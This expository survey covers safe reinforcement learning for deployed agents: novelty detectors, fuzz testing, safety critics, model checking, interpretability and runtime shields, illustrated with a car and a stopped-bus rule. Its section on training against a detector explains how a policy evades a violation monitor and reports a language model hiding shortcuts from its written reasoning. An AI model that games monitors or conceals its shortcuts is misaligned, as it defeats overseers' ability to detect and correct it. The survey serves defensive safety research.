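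Replaying the incident in a simulator with a corrected object list can show which component was at fault. If the car now brakes, the fault was in the perception system, and if it still drives on, the fault was in the policy. The distinction is less clear for a policy that chooses actions directly from camera images, because retraining it also retrains its perception. Retraining can help if the network failed to detect a mattress, but only if the camera recorded it.

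### Four kinds of novelty

In *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023) trained agents on simple games and simulated robots, then changed something and recorded how quickly various detectors flagged the change. They define a novelty as any sudden, permanent and unanticipated change in what the agent observes or how the world responds. Their experiments include hard examples of four kinds of novelty that call for different corrections.

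*NovGrid* (2022) extends the MiniGrid test environment so that objects and dynamics can change after training. In one grid world, an agent learns to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, and then lava appears in its path. Stepping into the lava ends the run, but nothing in the agent's experience indicates this. Someone has to supply the information, or the agent has to learn it by stepping into the lava.

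A known object can also appear in a new place or from a new side. An agent that always walks through a door from left to right never sees the back of it. When Zollicoffer and colleagues started the agent on the right, their detector flagged the back of the door as a novelty, although the door was harmless and not new. The actual novelty in this test was a goal that no longer worked, which the detector identified with an accuracy of only 0.49. Training the agent from both sides raised this to 0.91 without adding a new class or rule.

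The researchers changed the colour of the cars in Freeway, an Atari game in which the agent crosses a road. The recoloured cars are as dangerous as before, so any rule about avoiding cars still holds. The correction is to teach the perception system to recognise them as cars. Treating them as a new class would discard everything the agent had learned about cars.

A change in dynamics may be the hardest kind to notice. When the researchers altered the damping of a simulated four-legged robot, each camera image still looked ordinary, and only the motion from one image to the next differed. Perfect object recognition would not help, because the policy has to learn that the same command now produces a different movement.

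### Measuring unfamiliarity

The simplest way to detect novelty is to measure how far an observation is from the training data. Engineers record normal operation and compute the mean μ and covariance Σ of some features x, such as speed and distance. The Mahalanobis score of a new observation is then

z = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

With one feature, the squared Mahalanobis distance is the squared number of standard deviations from the mean. If speeds average 50 km/h with a standard deviation of 10, a car at 80 km/h scores 3² = 9. With several features, the distance also uses their covariance, so unusual combinations score higher. A speed of 60 km/h and a gap of five metres to the car in front may each be common but rarely occur together.

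Another method trains several networks, usually to predict the next state, on different random samples of the same data and measures how much their predictions differ. The networks tend to disagree more where they had little training data. The version that Mittag and colleagues tested does not compare the predictions with what happened next, so it raises no alarm if all the networks make the same mistake.

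The third method uses a world model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. A large difference between the predicted and actual next state suggests that something has changed. This can reveal changed dynamics even when each observation looks normal on its own. However, the error is only available after the agent has acted, which is too late if the action was stepping into lava.

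All three methods produce a score, and someone has to decide how high it must be to trigger an alarm. Zollicoffer and colleagues object that choosing this threshold well requires some idea of what the novelty will look like. They derive one from the world model instead. Their model compresses each camera image x into a short code z, which it can also predict from the history h alone. The detector raises an alarm when this inequality fails:

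KL[p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h)] ≤ KL[p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|∅)] − KL[p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|∅,x)]

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and ∅ stands for an empty history. The left side is how much the new image changes the model's prediction from history. The right side is how much the image alone improves on a guess made with neither image nor history. In familiar surroundings, the left side might be 1 and the right side 9 − 3 = 6, so there is no alarm. When something new appears, the history no longer predicts the image, and the left side might rise to 8. The image alone also improves the guess less, so the right side might fall to 9 − 7 = 2, and the detector raises an alarm.

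### How well detectors work

*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) has the most thorough recent comparison of detectors. They tested fifteen detectors in six simulated environments, with ten separately trained policies in each. The faults were noisy sensors, sensors that dropped out, a sudden shift in all readings, and a sticking actuator. In the table, AUC is the probability that a step with a fault scores higher than a normal step, so 0.5 is chance. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal steps that a detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the faulty ones. The delay is measured at a different threshold, where each detector flags about 5% of normal steps.

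| Detector | AUC | False-alarm rate | Delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from training data | 0.827 | 38.5% | 53.1 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.864 | 34.5% | 27.1 |
| Prediction error, one model | 0.911 | 24.0% | 11.8 |
| Prediction error, ensemble | 0.917 | 22.0% | 12.5 |
| Forward and backward prediction | 0.958 | 12.8% | 11.1 |

The detector in the last row compares how well one model predicts the next state with how well a second, backward model reconstructs the previous one. A version without the backward model had a similar AUC and raised its alarms about two steps sooner, and Mittag and colleagues recommend using that version. Most of the improvement seems to come from simpler techniques, especially averaging the score over the last 20 steps.

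Even the best false-alarm rate would be hard to tolerate, because a car that makes ten decisions a second would flag more than one normal step every second. Operators could raise the threshold, but they would then miss more faults.

Some changes are much harder to detect than these. In the earlier benchmark, which used a simulated lunar lander, Mittag and colleagues altered the dynamics only when the main engine fired. The best detector had an AUC of 0.636 and flagged 87.6% of normal steps to catch 95% of the altered ones. For delayed observations, the best AUC was only 0.697, because an observation from a few steps ago looks normal. A good AUC also doesn't guarantee a timely alarm. The ensemble prediction-error detector had the best average AUC, 0.874, but its threshold was the highest score it had given to normal data, and it took an average of 272 steps out of a possible 334 to raise an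 alarm.

The benchmark also revealed a flaw in how researchers often test detectors. The faults always began a third of the way into a flight, so a detector whose scores rise towards the end of any flight can appear to detect them. One such detector, which measures how quickly similar trajectories diverge, had an AUC of 0.90. When the researchers compared each faulty step with the same moment of a fault-free flight, its AUC fell to 0.54. Published results without this control may be too optimistic.

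Neither of these studies introduced a new object. The experiments by Zollicoffer and colleagues are closer to the mattress example. Their detector's false-alarm rate was at most about 1% in every unchanged environment, while an established ensemble method averaged 27.5% in the robot simulations and 30.8% in the Atari games. These rates can't be compared with those in the table, because the researchers didn't set the threshold to catch 95% of novelties. The new detector's AUC was only 0.73 for the lava, about the same as the alternatives, and 0.51 for the robot with altered damping, barely better than guessing.

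### Unfamiliar is not the same as dangerous

The same detector had an AUC of at least 0.99 when the researchers made the games easier by disabling the monkeys that attack the player in Kangaroo or giving the submarine in Seaquest unlimited oxygen. It therefore distinguished these two harmless changes from normal play almost perfectly but did much worse on the deadly one. This is not really a defect, because the score measures how far an observation departs from a prediction, not how harmful it is. An alarm is a reason to estimate separately how harmful it would be to continue.

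These detectors can also make the reverse error and miss danger in a familiar situation. For example, a new law against passing stopped buses changes nothing that the car's sensors record, so none of the detectors would react to it. Finding such violations requires searching for them.

Zollicoffer and colleagues suggest that an agent could halt after an alarm and wait for an operator, or adapt its policy by itself. Halting is sensible for a robot arm but not for a car in the fast lane. Sreenivas and Rao, in *Safe Deployment of a Reinforcement Learning Robot Using Self Stabilization*, give a condition on a robot's states and actions that guarantees it can return to safety by itself after a disturbance pushes it outside the states it trained on. An engineer would have to show that the condition holds before relying on the guarantee, which seems difficult when the disturbance is an object nobody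 has described.

### Rules about objects

A person who has never seen a particular obstacle still knows not to walk into it. Researchers in open-world reinforcement learning, which studies agents that meet things their designers did not anticipate, try to give agents this kind of general knowledge. In an early version, *Don't do it*, Nikonova, Xue and Renz (2022) wrote rules about spatial relations by hand. One rule forbids moving up when an object is close to the agent and directly north of it. If the policy chooses a forbidden action, the program replaces it with a random permitted one.

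The rule does not depend on what o is, so it could apply to an object that has no name yet. But "avoid everything nearby" is a bad rule in Frostbite, one of the five games in the experiments, where the agent has to jump onto floating platforms to stay out of the water. The researchers therefore wrote separate rules for each game. With these rules, the best score in Ms. Pac-Man rose from 2,780 to 3,820. Deaths during training fell in every game, but not to zero, because the rules cover only the next step.

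*Efficient Open-world Reinforcement Learning via Knowledge Distillation and Autonomous Rule Discovery* (Nikonova, Xue and Renz, 2023) describes an agent that works out the rules for itself. Each time the agent dies, it stores the spatial relations and its action. A program then searches for short logical rules that cover these deaths, such as "if there is an enemy to the right, don't go right". The rules override forbidden actions as before, and they also guide further training, which pushes the network towards a copy of its own policy in which forbidden actions have zero probability. People can read the rules and edit them in a text file while the agent runs. This is an attractive way to correct the agent, although deleting a rule would not undo what the network had already learned from it.

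The agent did best in a road-crossing game, over 900 levels that mostly changed the speed or direction of the cars. Its performance dropped slightly and soon recovered, while two standard agents had usually not recovered after 1,000 attempts. But the cars were known objects, so Super Mario Bros. is a better test of new ones. Its later levels add new enemies, layouts and colours. The agent's performance dropped sharply there, although it relearned faster than the others.

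Several features of the method would cause problems outside a game. The agent detects novelty when its total reward falls, which for a car could be after the crash. It then erases its record of past deaths and starts learning rules again, so it may discard rules that still hold. It also ignores any combination of relations and action that it has recorded fewer than ten times, so a rule about a new object may take ten deaths to learn. In the games with simple grids, the agent receives the true positions of all objects. The rules permit every action when the list of nearby objects is empty, so they offer no protection against a mattress that the perception system missed.

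Later work reduces deaths by having the agent learn a world model made of explicit rules. The thesis *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) found that agents could update such a model quickly and practise in it, which left less to learn in the changed world. It also suggests that explicit rules make it easier to separate knowledge that must change from knowledge that can stay. The method in *One Life to Learn* (2025) infers the rules of a hostile world from a single life, and it outperformed a strong baseline in 16 of 23 scenarios.

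Reusing old rules can also do harm. In *AI Learning and Conceptual Transfer in the Game of Hidden Rules* (2026), agents that represented the game in terms of objects learned new rules faster when these resembled the old ones, but did systematically worse when the old and new rules were incompatible. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) address this in *RoleWorld* by attaching rules to an object's role instead of its name. They tested agents based on large language models in a survival game where cows are normally food but are hostile in some versions, so an agent that relies on the name "cow" walks up to an animal that attacks it.

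RoleWorld keeps a probability for each role an object might have, and multiplies it by how well that role predicted what just happened. Suppose the agent starts out 95% sure that cows are harmless, then loses health next to one. If this would happen 1% of the time near a harmless cow and 50% of the time near a hostile one, the probability that the cow is hostile rises from 5% to 72%. The correction is very selective because it changes only the cow's role and leaves the rules about food and enemies as they were. Xiao and colleagues report robust performance in worlds where familiar objects behave very differently. However, every role has to come from the original world, so RoleWorld has no role for an object that does something entirely new.

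General-purpose models have improved quickly at this kind of learning. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games with no stated rules or goals, in which each game's levels share the same mechanics but add new objects and constraints (*VISTA*, 2026). In *OPINE-World*, Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026) had models write a program describing the game, with provisional objects that the models could revise. This raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 1.5% to 78.4%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with only the standard setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has reached 100% with a special setup (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

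These scores measure efficiency. As *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains, a model that takes 100 actions on a level that a skilled human finishes in 10 gets (10/100)², or 1%. The scoring has no separate penalty for harm, so touching an unknown object to see what it does is often a good move. RoleWorld also encourages the agent to test an object when its role is uncertain and would affect the next decision. On a road, such a test may cause the accident that the correction was supposed to prevent.

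## Detecting and locating the unsafe behaviour

Novelty detectors don't detect changes in the law, so engineers have to find violations by comparing what the policy does with what the current requirements allow. They can take a fleet off the road once they know that the policy breaks a requirement somewhere, but to correct it selectively they also need to know in which situations this happens. To edit the network itself, they may also need to know which part of it produces the violation. Otherwise they could weaken a feature that the network uses for both buses and delivery trucks.

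### Replaying recorded situations

The easiest method is to run the new cost function over old driving logs. If a fleet's logs contain 3,000 encounters with stopped buses, a program can list every pass that would now be unlawful, with its time and place. This needs no simulator, but the logs must contain whatever the rule depends on. If passing is unlawful only while the bus's red lights are flashing, a log entry of "bus, stationary" is not enough, and someone has to check the camera recordings.

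If the program finds no violations in the 3,000 encounters, a standard rule of thumb lets engineers be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 in 3,000, or one in a thousand. A fleet that meets 100,000 stopped buses a year could still pass 100 of them unlawfully.

Replay is less useful for testing a corrected policy. Engineers can feed the policy a recorded state and confirm that it now chooses to wait, but the next recorded state still has the car halfway past the bus. *Detecting Silent Action-Interface Mismatch with Calibrated Relational World Models* (2026) acknowledges the same limit in its tests on recorded robot movements. The researchers altered the recorded actions, but each following state was still the outcome of the original action. Replay therefore checks one decision at a time and cannot show whether waiting behind the bus would lead the car into new trouble.

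### Searching a simulator for failures

A simulator can continue from the changed action, and it can also produce situations that no car has met. Fuzz testing, a technique from software engineering, generates large numbers of inputs and keeps those that make a program fail. For a driving policy, the input is a starting situation. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared five search methods with plain random testing, giving each twelve hours to find failures in the same policy in the CARLA driving simulator. In each starting situation, 66 numbers set the route, the weather and the positions of other vehicles. The table shows averages over five attempts, and its last column counts groups of crashes with similar trajectories.

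| Search method | Tests run | Unique crashes | Groups of similar crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 1,909 | 291 | 2.0 |
| QDFuzz | 2,175 | 195 | 4.2 |
| Generative model | 2,380 | 188 | 10.4 |
| Random testing | 2,377 | 157 | 6.2 |
| CureFuzz | 2,217 | 140 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 2,067 | 77 | 8.4 |

MDPFuzz, which uses light guidance to choose which situations to alter next, found nearly twice as many crashes as random testing. But most were repeats of the same few crashes, and the total varied widely between runs. The methods hardly overlapped in which starting situations led to crashes. An engineer who fixed everything MDPFuzz found would probably leave many other faults in place, so it makes sense to combine several methods.

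The definition of a crash matters too. In the CARLA tests, a run counted as a crash if the car hit something or failed to reach its destination within 200 steps. A car that lawfully waited behind a bus and ran out of time would count as having crashed, so a correction that taught it to wait could appear to make it less safe. *EAST* (2026), a method for testing robots in simulation, records ordinary task failures separately from safety violations. It also checks that the policy encountered the condition being tested, so a car that turned off before reaching the bus would not count as having passed.

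Some generated situations are impossible for any driver. Kang and colleagues counted a failure only if a second, independently trained policy completed the same situation. This removes impossible tests, but also hard ones that both policies fail but a better driver would survive. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) instead uses a "threat function", the probability of failure if the car takes a given first action and a fixed baseline policy then takes over. The paper counts a failure as avoidable if a car that always chose the action with the lowest threat would have escaped it.

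Engineers will want to rerun the failed tests after each correction. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) selects tests that are hard for many different policies, to save simulator time. That is sensible for a general suite, but the fault that prompted a correction may be specific to one policy, so the tests that expose it should stay in the suite even if other policies pass them.

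### When a violation becomes unavoidable

The mistake that causes a failure may come earlier than the agent's last action. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) gives an example from CartPole, a simulated task in which a cart moves along a short track to keep a pole upright. When the cart is close to the right end and the pole leans far to the right, the agent has to push right to catch the pole, which sends the cart off the track. Pushing left would presumably drop the pole, so the agent had to act differently earlier to avoid failing.

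The same thing can happen with a traffic rule. Suppose the law forbids passing a stopped bus, and a car approaches one on a wet road:

| State | If the car drives on | If the car brakes |
|---|---|---|
| A: 60 metres from the bus | B | stops behind the bus |
| B: 30 metres from the bus | C | stops behind the bus, or slides to C |
| C: 10 metres from the bus | D | D |
| D: passing the bus | – | – |

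In C, the car is too close to the bus to stop and has to swerve past it. Only D is forbidden, so D alone starts with the label "unsafe". A program then passes the label backwards. Both actions in C lead to D, so C is unsafe. In B, driving on leads to C and braking may lead there too. Neither action guarantees safety, so B is also unsafe. In A, the car can brake and wait behind the bus for as long as necessary, so A is safe and the label goes no further back.

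Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, express this as a formula. V(s) is 1 for every forbidden state, and for all others

V(s) = min over actions a of [ max over possible next states s′ of V(s′) ]

We take the minimum over actions because the agent chooses its action, and the maximum over outcomes because it has to be ready for the worst one. If a state has V = 1, no policy can guarantee avoiding a violation from there. Schmalz and Jain call an action that may take the agent from a safe state to an unsafe one a "fault". In this example, the fault is driving on in A, two steps before the car does anything unlawful. Changing only what the car does in C would achieve nothing.

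Other researchers describe the same idea in terms of viability. In *Viability of Future Actions* (2025), the "viability kernel" is the set of states from which an agent can avoid failure forever. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a robot that has stumbled beyond recovery but has not yet hit the ground. Under its definitions, the robot's state is safe but unviable.

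B gets the same label as C even if the car slides only once in every hundred times it brakes in B. An engineer who looked only at the labels might conclude that it no longer matters what the car does in B, although braking there nearly always works.

Passing labels backwards takes time proportional to the number of transitions, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe them. The method ran out of memory on Schmalz and Jain's test problems, some of which had 80 variables. Their alternative tries to construct a safe policy from a single starting state, changing an action only when it turns out to lead somewhere unsafe. It decided nearly all the cases within a second.

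The algorithm also works well with counterexample search, which finds a run that ends in a violation. The algorithm then checks the states along that run to find the last safe one. However, it needs a complete list of the possible outcomes of every action, which engineers can write for a puzzle or a simple machine but not for a road with other drivers.

### Safety critics

Without such a list, a neural network can learn to estimate the danger from experience. A safety critic is an action-value function for cost instead of reward. It estimates the total future cost of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards:

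Q_c(s,a) = c(s,a) + γ E[Q_c(s′,a′)]

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy chooses there. Suppose entering D has a cost of 1 and γ is 1. If the policy drives on in both A and B, then Q_c(A, drive on) is 1, so an accurate critic gives a warning in A, while the car can still stop. If the policy drives on in A but brakes in B, Q_c(A, drive on) is only 0.01. Unlike the labels, the critic can therefore show how dangerous a choice is.

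When only the rules have changed, engineers can train a new critic on the relabelled recordings without changing the policy. They can then list the recorded or simulated states where the policy's chosen action has a high estimated cost. The list would include states like A, which a search for unlawful actions would miss.

The accuracy of a cost critic's estimates depends on the experience it learns from. *RECREG* (2026) proves that its learning rule for the critic converges to the right values, but the proof assumes that the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often. A deployed car that always brakes early does not meet this assumption, because it produces no data about braking late. *Adversarial Behavior Exclusion for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rahman, Liu and Alqahtani) addresses this by training a second policy, the adversary, to cause as many violations as possible in a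 simulator, and then using the adversary's critic as the detector.

This gives the critic plenty of data on dangerous situations, but its output becomes the expected cost if an adversary takes over after the next action. A car waiting lawfully behind a bus might get a high score because an adversary could pull out immediately, even if the real policy never would.

Like a novelty detector, a safety critic needs a threshold, which Rahman and colleagues set separately for each environment. Discounting makes the threshold harder to choose. With γ = 0.9, a violation that is certain to happen in 20 steps scores 0.12, the same as a 12% chance of a violation now. The immediate risk may call for emergency braking, while the later violation leaves time for a gentler response.

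An accurate alarm is useless if it comes too late. *RESCUE* (2026) therefore judges alarms on robots by what an intervention could still achieve. On the wet road, an alarm at B gives the car a 99% chance of braking successfully, while an alarm at C is correct but too late for braking to help. *RESCUE* treats recoverability as dependent on both the state and the intervention, so C would be recoverable if the car could steer onto an empty hard shoulder.

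### Proving where a policy is safe

Searches and critics can find violations but can't show that there are none. Probabilistic model checking can show this if engineers have a complete model of the agent's environment, which lists every state and the probability of each outcome of each action. Since the policy determines the action in every state, combining it with the model produces a Markov chain, in which each state leads to the next with a fixed probability. A program can then compute the probability of a violation from the chain.

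Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, gives this example of a requirement:

P≥0.99(¬collision U goal)

U means "until", and the formula means that, with a probability of at least 0.99, the robot reaches its goal without a collision on the way. Gross uses a tool called COOL-MC, which starts from the initial state, queries the policy for its action, adds the states that could follow, and repeats this until it has covered every state the policy can reach. It then passes the chain to a model checker called Storm, which computes the probability.

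For the car that drives on in A and brakes in B, the checker would calculate a 1% chance of a violation. An engineer who simulated the approach 100 times would have a 37% chance of seeing no violation. But the 1% depends on the model's assumption about how often cars slide, and if the true figure is 5%, the checker's answer is wrong despite its precision.

Gross's experiments also show why a corrected policy needs to be checked again. Large language models wrote the weights of small policy networks, then edited them to agree better with a set of known optimal actions. In one of six runs with a safety requirement about fuel reserves, the edits raised agreement to 98.4% but broke the requirement. Model checking detected the violation, and one more round of edits fixed it. High average agreement is weak evidence of safety if the few remaining errors can lead to a violation.

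Model checking has mostly been applied to small problems. In *On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods* (Nouwou Mindom, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2021), the agent crosses a six-by-six grid while avoiding an adversary. *COOL-MC* (2026) applies model checking to a more practical task, managing a stock of blood platelets, though such a stock is much easier to model than a street.

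Another kind of tool checks the network without a model of the surroundings. An engineer specifies a range of inputs, such as all sensor readings that could come from a stopped bus 20 to 40 metres ahead, and a forbidden output, in this case passing the bus. The tool calculates bounds on the network's outputs over that range. If the value of passing always lies between 6 and 7 and the value of waiting between 8 and 9, the car never passes in that range. If the bounds overlap, the result is inconclusive, and the tool splits the range into smaller pieces and tries again. In the worst case, the number of pieces grows exponentially.

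Some of these tools return every input in the range that leads to the forbidden action, which is what a selective correction needs. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) compares several. On a small aircraft collision-avoidance network, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to find all the unsafe inputs. An approximate method called RF-ProVe covered 90.5% of them in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%. On three harder control tasks, the approximate methods covered between 75% and 90% and took from 2 seconds to 11 minutes. A correction confined to the regions that such a tool finds could therefore leave up to a quarter of the unsafe inputs uncorrected.

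The policies in this comparison were simple networks with a few possible actions. Marzari and colleagues list policies with memory, groups of agents and transformers (the architecture behind large language models) as open problems. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) addresses policies with memory. Its method samples the internal states that the policy actually reaches and estimates how often the policy misbehaves, with a bound on the error. This would suit a rule like the spoofing ban, where whether an order breaks the rule depends on the orders before it.

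These tools also check one decision at a time, so they would not flag driving on in A unless the engineer had already worked out, by passing labels backwards or with a critic, that driving on there is a fault.

### Looking inside the network

If engineers know in which situations the agent behaves unsafely, they can often correct the policy without knowing how the network produces the behaviour. Finding the part of the network responsible could make a correction more selective, but methods for this are at an early stage.

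*Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) describes a method called VERINTER, which removes connections from the network and then runs the model checker again. If the probability of staying safe falls, the connections mattered for safety. Removing all the connections from one input shows how much the policy relies on that input. In a simulated taxi task, the policy still completed both of its jobs with probability 1 without one coordinate of the passenger's location. In a task called Avoidance, removing the input x reduced the probability of avoiding collisions from 0.68 to 0.25.

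Cutting an input's connections has the same effect as setting the input to zero. If x is a position, zero may be a real place, so the policy acts as if the agent were always there. The fall to 0.25 shows that the policy uses x, but some of the fall may come from this false position.

More importantly, these tests locate what safe behaviour depends on, whereas engineers correcting a violation need to find a set of connections whose removal stops the violation and changes nothing else. VERINTER could in principle test any candidate set, but there are too many to try. A layer with 1,000 connections has about 500,000 pairs, and each would need its own run of the model checker. Gross and Spieker found no layer that consistently mattered most, so their results don't narrow the search to one layer. The method also works only for policies without memory in fully modelled environments, and all five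 test environments were small.

Another approach is to train the network so that its parts are easier to tell apart. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, describes a training method that favours few and short connections. This produces modules, which are groups of neurons with a common function, and an algorithm finds them from the pattern of connections. In simple two- and three-dimensional grid worlds, separate modules handled movement along different axes. The researchers confirmed this by changing the weights, for instance to switch a module off, and observing how the agent moved. They also discovered that one agent had learned a proxy for its task, and slightly changed its input so that it learned the intended task.

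That discovery shows how a diagnosis can lead to a correction. But a module for moving left and right is too coarse for a traffic rule, because switching it off would stop the car from steering. The stopped-bus rule would need a module that responds to buses but not to trucks, which a network trained under the old rule may never have developed. Engineers also have to choose this kind of training before deployment, so it can't help with an ordinary network already on the road.

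### Training against a detector

If engineers train the policy using the output of a violation detector as a penalty, the output can fall either because the policy has stopped committing the violation or because it has found a version that the detector misses.

Suppose a detector learned to recognise unlawful passes from recordings in which cars passed in the lane next to the bus. An ordinary pass has a value of 10 and a detector score of 0.9. Waiting has a value of 8 and a score of 0. Passing wide, in the far lane, is slightly slower and has a value of 9.5, but it looks unlike the recordings and scores only 0.1. With a penalty of 5 times the score, the values become 5.5 for the ordinary pass, 8 for waiting and 9 for the wide pass. The agent learns to pass wide, and the average score falls by almost 90%, although the car breaks the law as often as before. A penalty above 15 times the score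 would make waiting the best choice, but if the wide pass scored exactly 0, no multiple would be large enough.

This can happen even if the agent has no notion of being watched, because it moves to whichever action has the highest remaining value, as the trading agents may have done when they trained with the spoofing recogniser. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google accidentally produced a similar effect in a language model when a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

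A detector's accuracy before a policy is trained against it is weak evidence of its accuracy afterwards. Kang and colleagues trained monitors on crashes found by one search method, and these monitors typically recognised crashes found by other methods with over 95% accuracy. That result is encouraging for monitors that only raise alarms. But none of the policies had been trained against the monitors, so it doesn't show how accurate the monitors would be on a policy that had.

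Engineers can partly solve this by keeping a second detector out of training and using it only for testing. It should rely on different information from the first, such as the car's path on a map instead of its camera images, or both may miss the same cases. The second detector also becomes less useful as a test each time it is used. If engineers try twenty corrections and keep the one that scores best on it, they are selecting for unsafe behaviour that it misses.

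Violations are harder to disguise when the cost is computed directly from the rule. For example, a program can use a car's coordinates to check whether it is inside a restricted area, and this works well as long as the coordinates are right. Model checking has a similar advantage, because the checker computes the probability of a violation from every state the policy can reach in the model. But if the model of the road leaves out the far lane, the checker can't find cases where the car uses that lane to overtake.

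## Blocking unsafe actions without changing the policy

Once engineers know where a policy breaks a rule, the quickest correction is often to intercept its actions and leave the network unchanged. A shield is a separate component that checks each action at run time and replaces forbidden ones. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted shields from earlier work on software and hardware systems to learning agents.

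### How a shield works

Take the car behind the stopped bus, whose network values passing at 10 and waiting at 8. The network proposes passing. The shield looks up which actions the rule permits in this state, finds that passing is not among them, and makes the car wait. Behind a delivery truck, passing is permitted, so the proposal goes through unchanged. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines this compactly. If π(s) is the policy's action in state s and ∇(s) is the set of permitted actions, the shielded policy is

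π∇(s) = π(s) if π(s) is in ∇(s), and otherwise some action from ∇(s)

If the agent has action values, the shield can replace an unsafe action with the permitted action that has the highest value. For continuous actions such as steering, it can use the permitted action closest to the proposed one.

The difficult part is working out ∇(s). On the wet road described earlier, the shield has to act 60 metres from the bus, because blocking the pass itself would be too late. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore compute the permitted actions in advance. Engineers supply the rule as a temporal-logic formula, along with a simplified model of what can follow each action. A program treats the problem as a game between the agent and its surroundings, finds the safe states in much the same way as passing labels backwards, and permits only actions certain to lead to another safe state.

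Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. To limit wear, the inlet valve has to keep each setting for at least three seconds. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres a second, so opening it can add 6 litres before the agent may close it again. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, even though the tank still has room. Otherwise, the agent can fill the tank in whatever way saves the most energy. They prove that the shield blocks an action only if, under the model, that action could lead to a violation of the safety rule.

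### What the guarantee depends on

The model has to include everything that can happen. It can be crude and include events that never occur, although the shield will then block more than it needs to. But if the valve can let in 3 litres a second and the model leaves that out, opening it at 93 litres can make the tank overflow, and the proof no longer applies. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that engineers seldom know the dynamics well enough, and builds shields whose guarantees hold for a range of transition probabilities.

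The shield also has to detect the hazard. It usually relies on the same sensors and perception software as the policy, so it can't protect the car from a mattress that the software missed.

Finally, the shield must permit at least one action in every state the agent can reach. The game-solving method ensures this if the agent starts in a state from which it can obey the rule. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly requires the shield's backup controller to cover the starting state. A rule change can violate this condition. If a law takes effect at midnight, a car halfway past a bus at that moment is already in the unsafe set. Engineers can avoid this by activating the rule while the car is parked. That doesn't work for an emergency geofence, so the shield also needs instructions for leaving the area.

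Sometimes no action is certain to be safe. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) describes probabilistic shields, which block an action only if the probability of staying safe after it is too low. On the wet road, a car that drives on at 60 metres and brakes at 30 avoids a violation 99% of the time. A shield with a 98% threshold would let the car drive on at 60 metres, but one with a 99.5% threshold would not.

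In large environments, the table of permitted actions becomes too big to compute and store. Könighofer and colleagues describe a shield that instead analyses the next few steps while the agent is running. There is no limit on how long this analysis can take, so it suits agents that can stop and wait for the answer, which a car in moving traffic usually can't do.

### The case for a shield after a rule change

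A shield handles a pure rule change well because its model stays valid and only the formula has to change. Engineers can write and test the new formula as soon as lawmakers publish the rule, then schedule it to activate on the day the rule takes effect. This would help a company meet California's requirement to provide updates by that date.

A shield doesn't change the policy's parameters, so it causes no catastrophic forgetting, and the car makes the same choice behind a delivery truck as before. In any single situation, a shield with an accurate rule is therefore as selective as a correction can be. It is less selective over a whole trip, because a car that waits behind a bus reaches the next junction later and may meet traffic it would otherwise have missed.

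A shield is also easy to reverse. If lawmakers repeal the rule, engineers can delete it from the shield, and the agent returns to its old behaviour. A company with fleets in two cities can use the same policy in both, with a different set of shield rules in each.

Building a new shield can be much faster than training a new network. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tested this on the cart that balances a pole, after making the pole 15 centimetres longer. The existing network failed in 3 of 1,000 runs. A new shield took 239 seconds to build and prevented the failures with eight interventions, while training networks of this size took at least 1,500 seconds. But this experiment, like most on outdated shields, tested a change in physics, so the argument that shields suit new laws rests more on reasoning than on measurement.

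### When the shield's model is out of date

A shield that hasn't changed can become unsafe when a vehicle's brakes wear. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (Stolz, Lüntzel et al., 2026) simulates a vehicle that must reach a goal without hitting any of ten round obstacles. The shield keeps the distance to each obstacle greater than the braking distance, mv²/2F, where m is the vehicle's mass, v its speed towards the obstacle and F its maximum braking force. With a mass of 1, a speed of 2 and a force of 2, the vehicle needs a distance of 1 to stop. If the force drops to 0.5, it needs a distance of 4, but a shield that still assumes a force of 2 lets it approach to a distance of 1.

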